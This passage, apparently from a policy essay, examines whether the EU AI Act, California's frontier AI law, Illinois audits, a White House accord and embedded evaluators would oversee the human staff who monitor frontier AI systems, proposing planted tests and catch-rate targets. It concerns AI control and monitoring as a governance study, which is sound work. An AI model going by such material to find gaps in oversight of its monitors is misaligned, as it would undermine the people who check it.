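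Much of the monitoring inside AI companies probably falls outside these articles. The Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education and assessing creditworthiness, and generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market. The articles would cover an agent that decides who gets a loan, but probably not OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026.

The list of high-risk uses also includes AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A company that uses AI to score its human monitors may therefore be operating a high-risk system, which would need its own competent overseer.

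None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on July 27 postponed them. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Rules for the developers themselves

Other rules apply to the developers of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting and triaging critical safety incidents and reporting them to outsiders. OpenAI (2026) says the framework explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

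The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also give employees who work on such risks a way to report serious dangers anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on what it has done and share the reports with its directors at least once a quarter. A reviewer whose manager had overruled an escalation could use this channel, but only if the danger was serious enough to qualify. The channel does not address problems that reviewers fail to notice.

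In September, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and promised to support state laws in the meantime (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such requirements could cover how well human monitors perform, but the proposal leaves the details to future legislation.

### Will outside checks reach the human monitors?

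Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer for an extended time. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

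Embedded evaluators are the more promising of the two for this purpose. An auditor who visits once a year can confirm that a company has an on-call rota and a 30-minute rule, but an evaluator who spends months there can also watch how staff handle a long run of false alarms, observe a Sunday night shift and run unexpected tests. However, earlier assessments of this kind looked mainly at the automated monitors, and neither chief executive's promise guarantees that the next ones will be different. The agreement with each evaluator would need to grant access to records of dismissed alerts and declined escalations, and permission to test staff without warning their managers.

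Illinois has put audits of AI developers into law, which makes them harder to abandon than a voluntary promise. Their value for overseeing human monitors depends on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the company's own published framework, a company that has promised only to page its staff quickly can pass by showing that it did so. A developer that wanted a more useful audit could add a target to its framework, such as a minimum catch rate on tests planted by outsiders, which the auditor would then have to check. The developer could also report the test results to its board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board-level Safety and Security Committee already review the repairs that followed the July incident, so the company wouldn't need a new body to receive the results.
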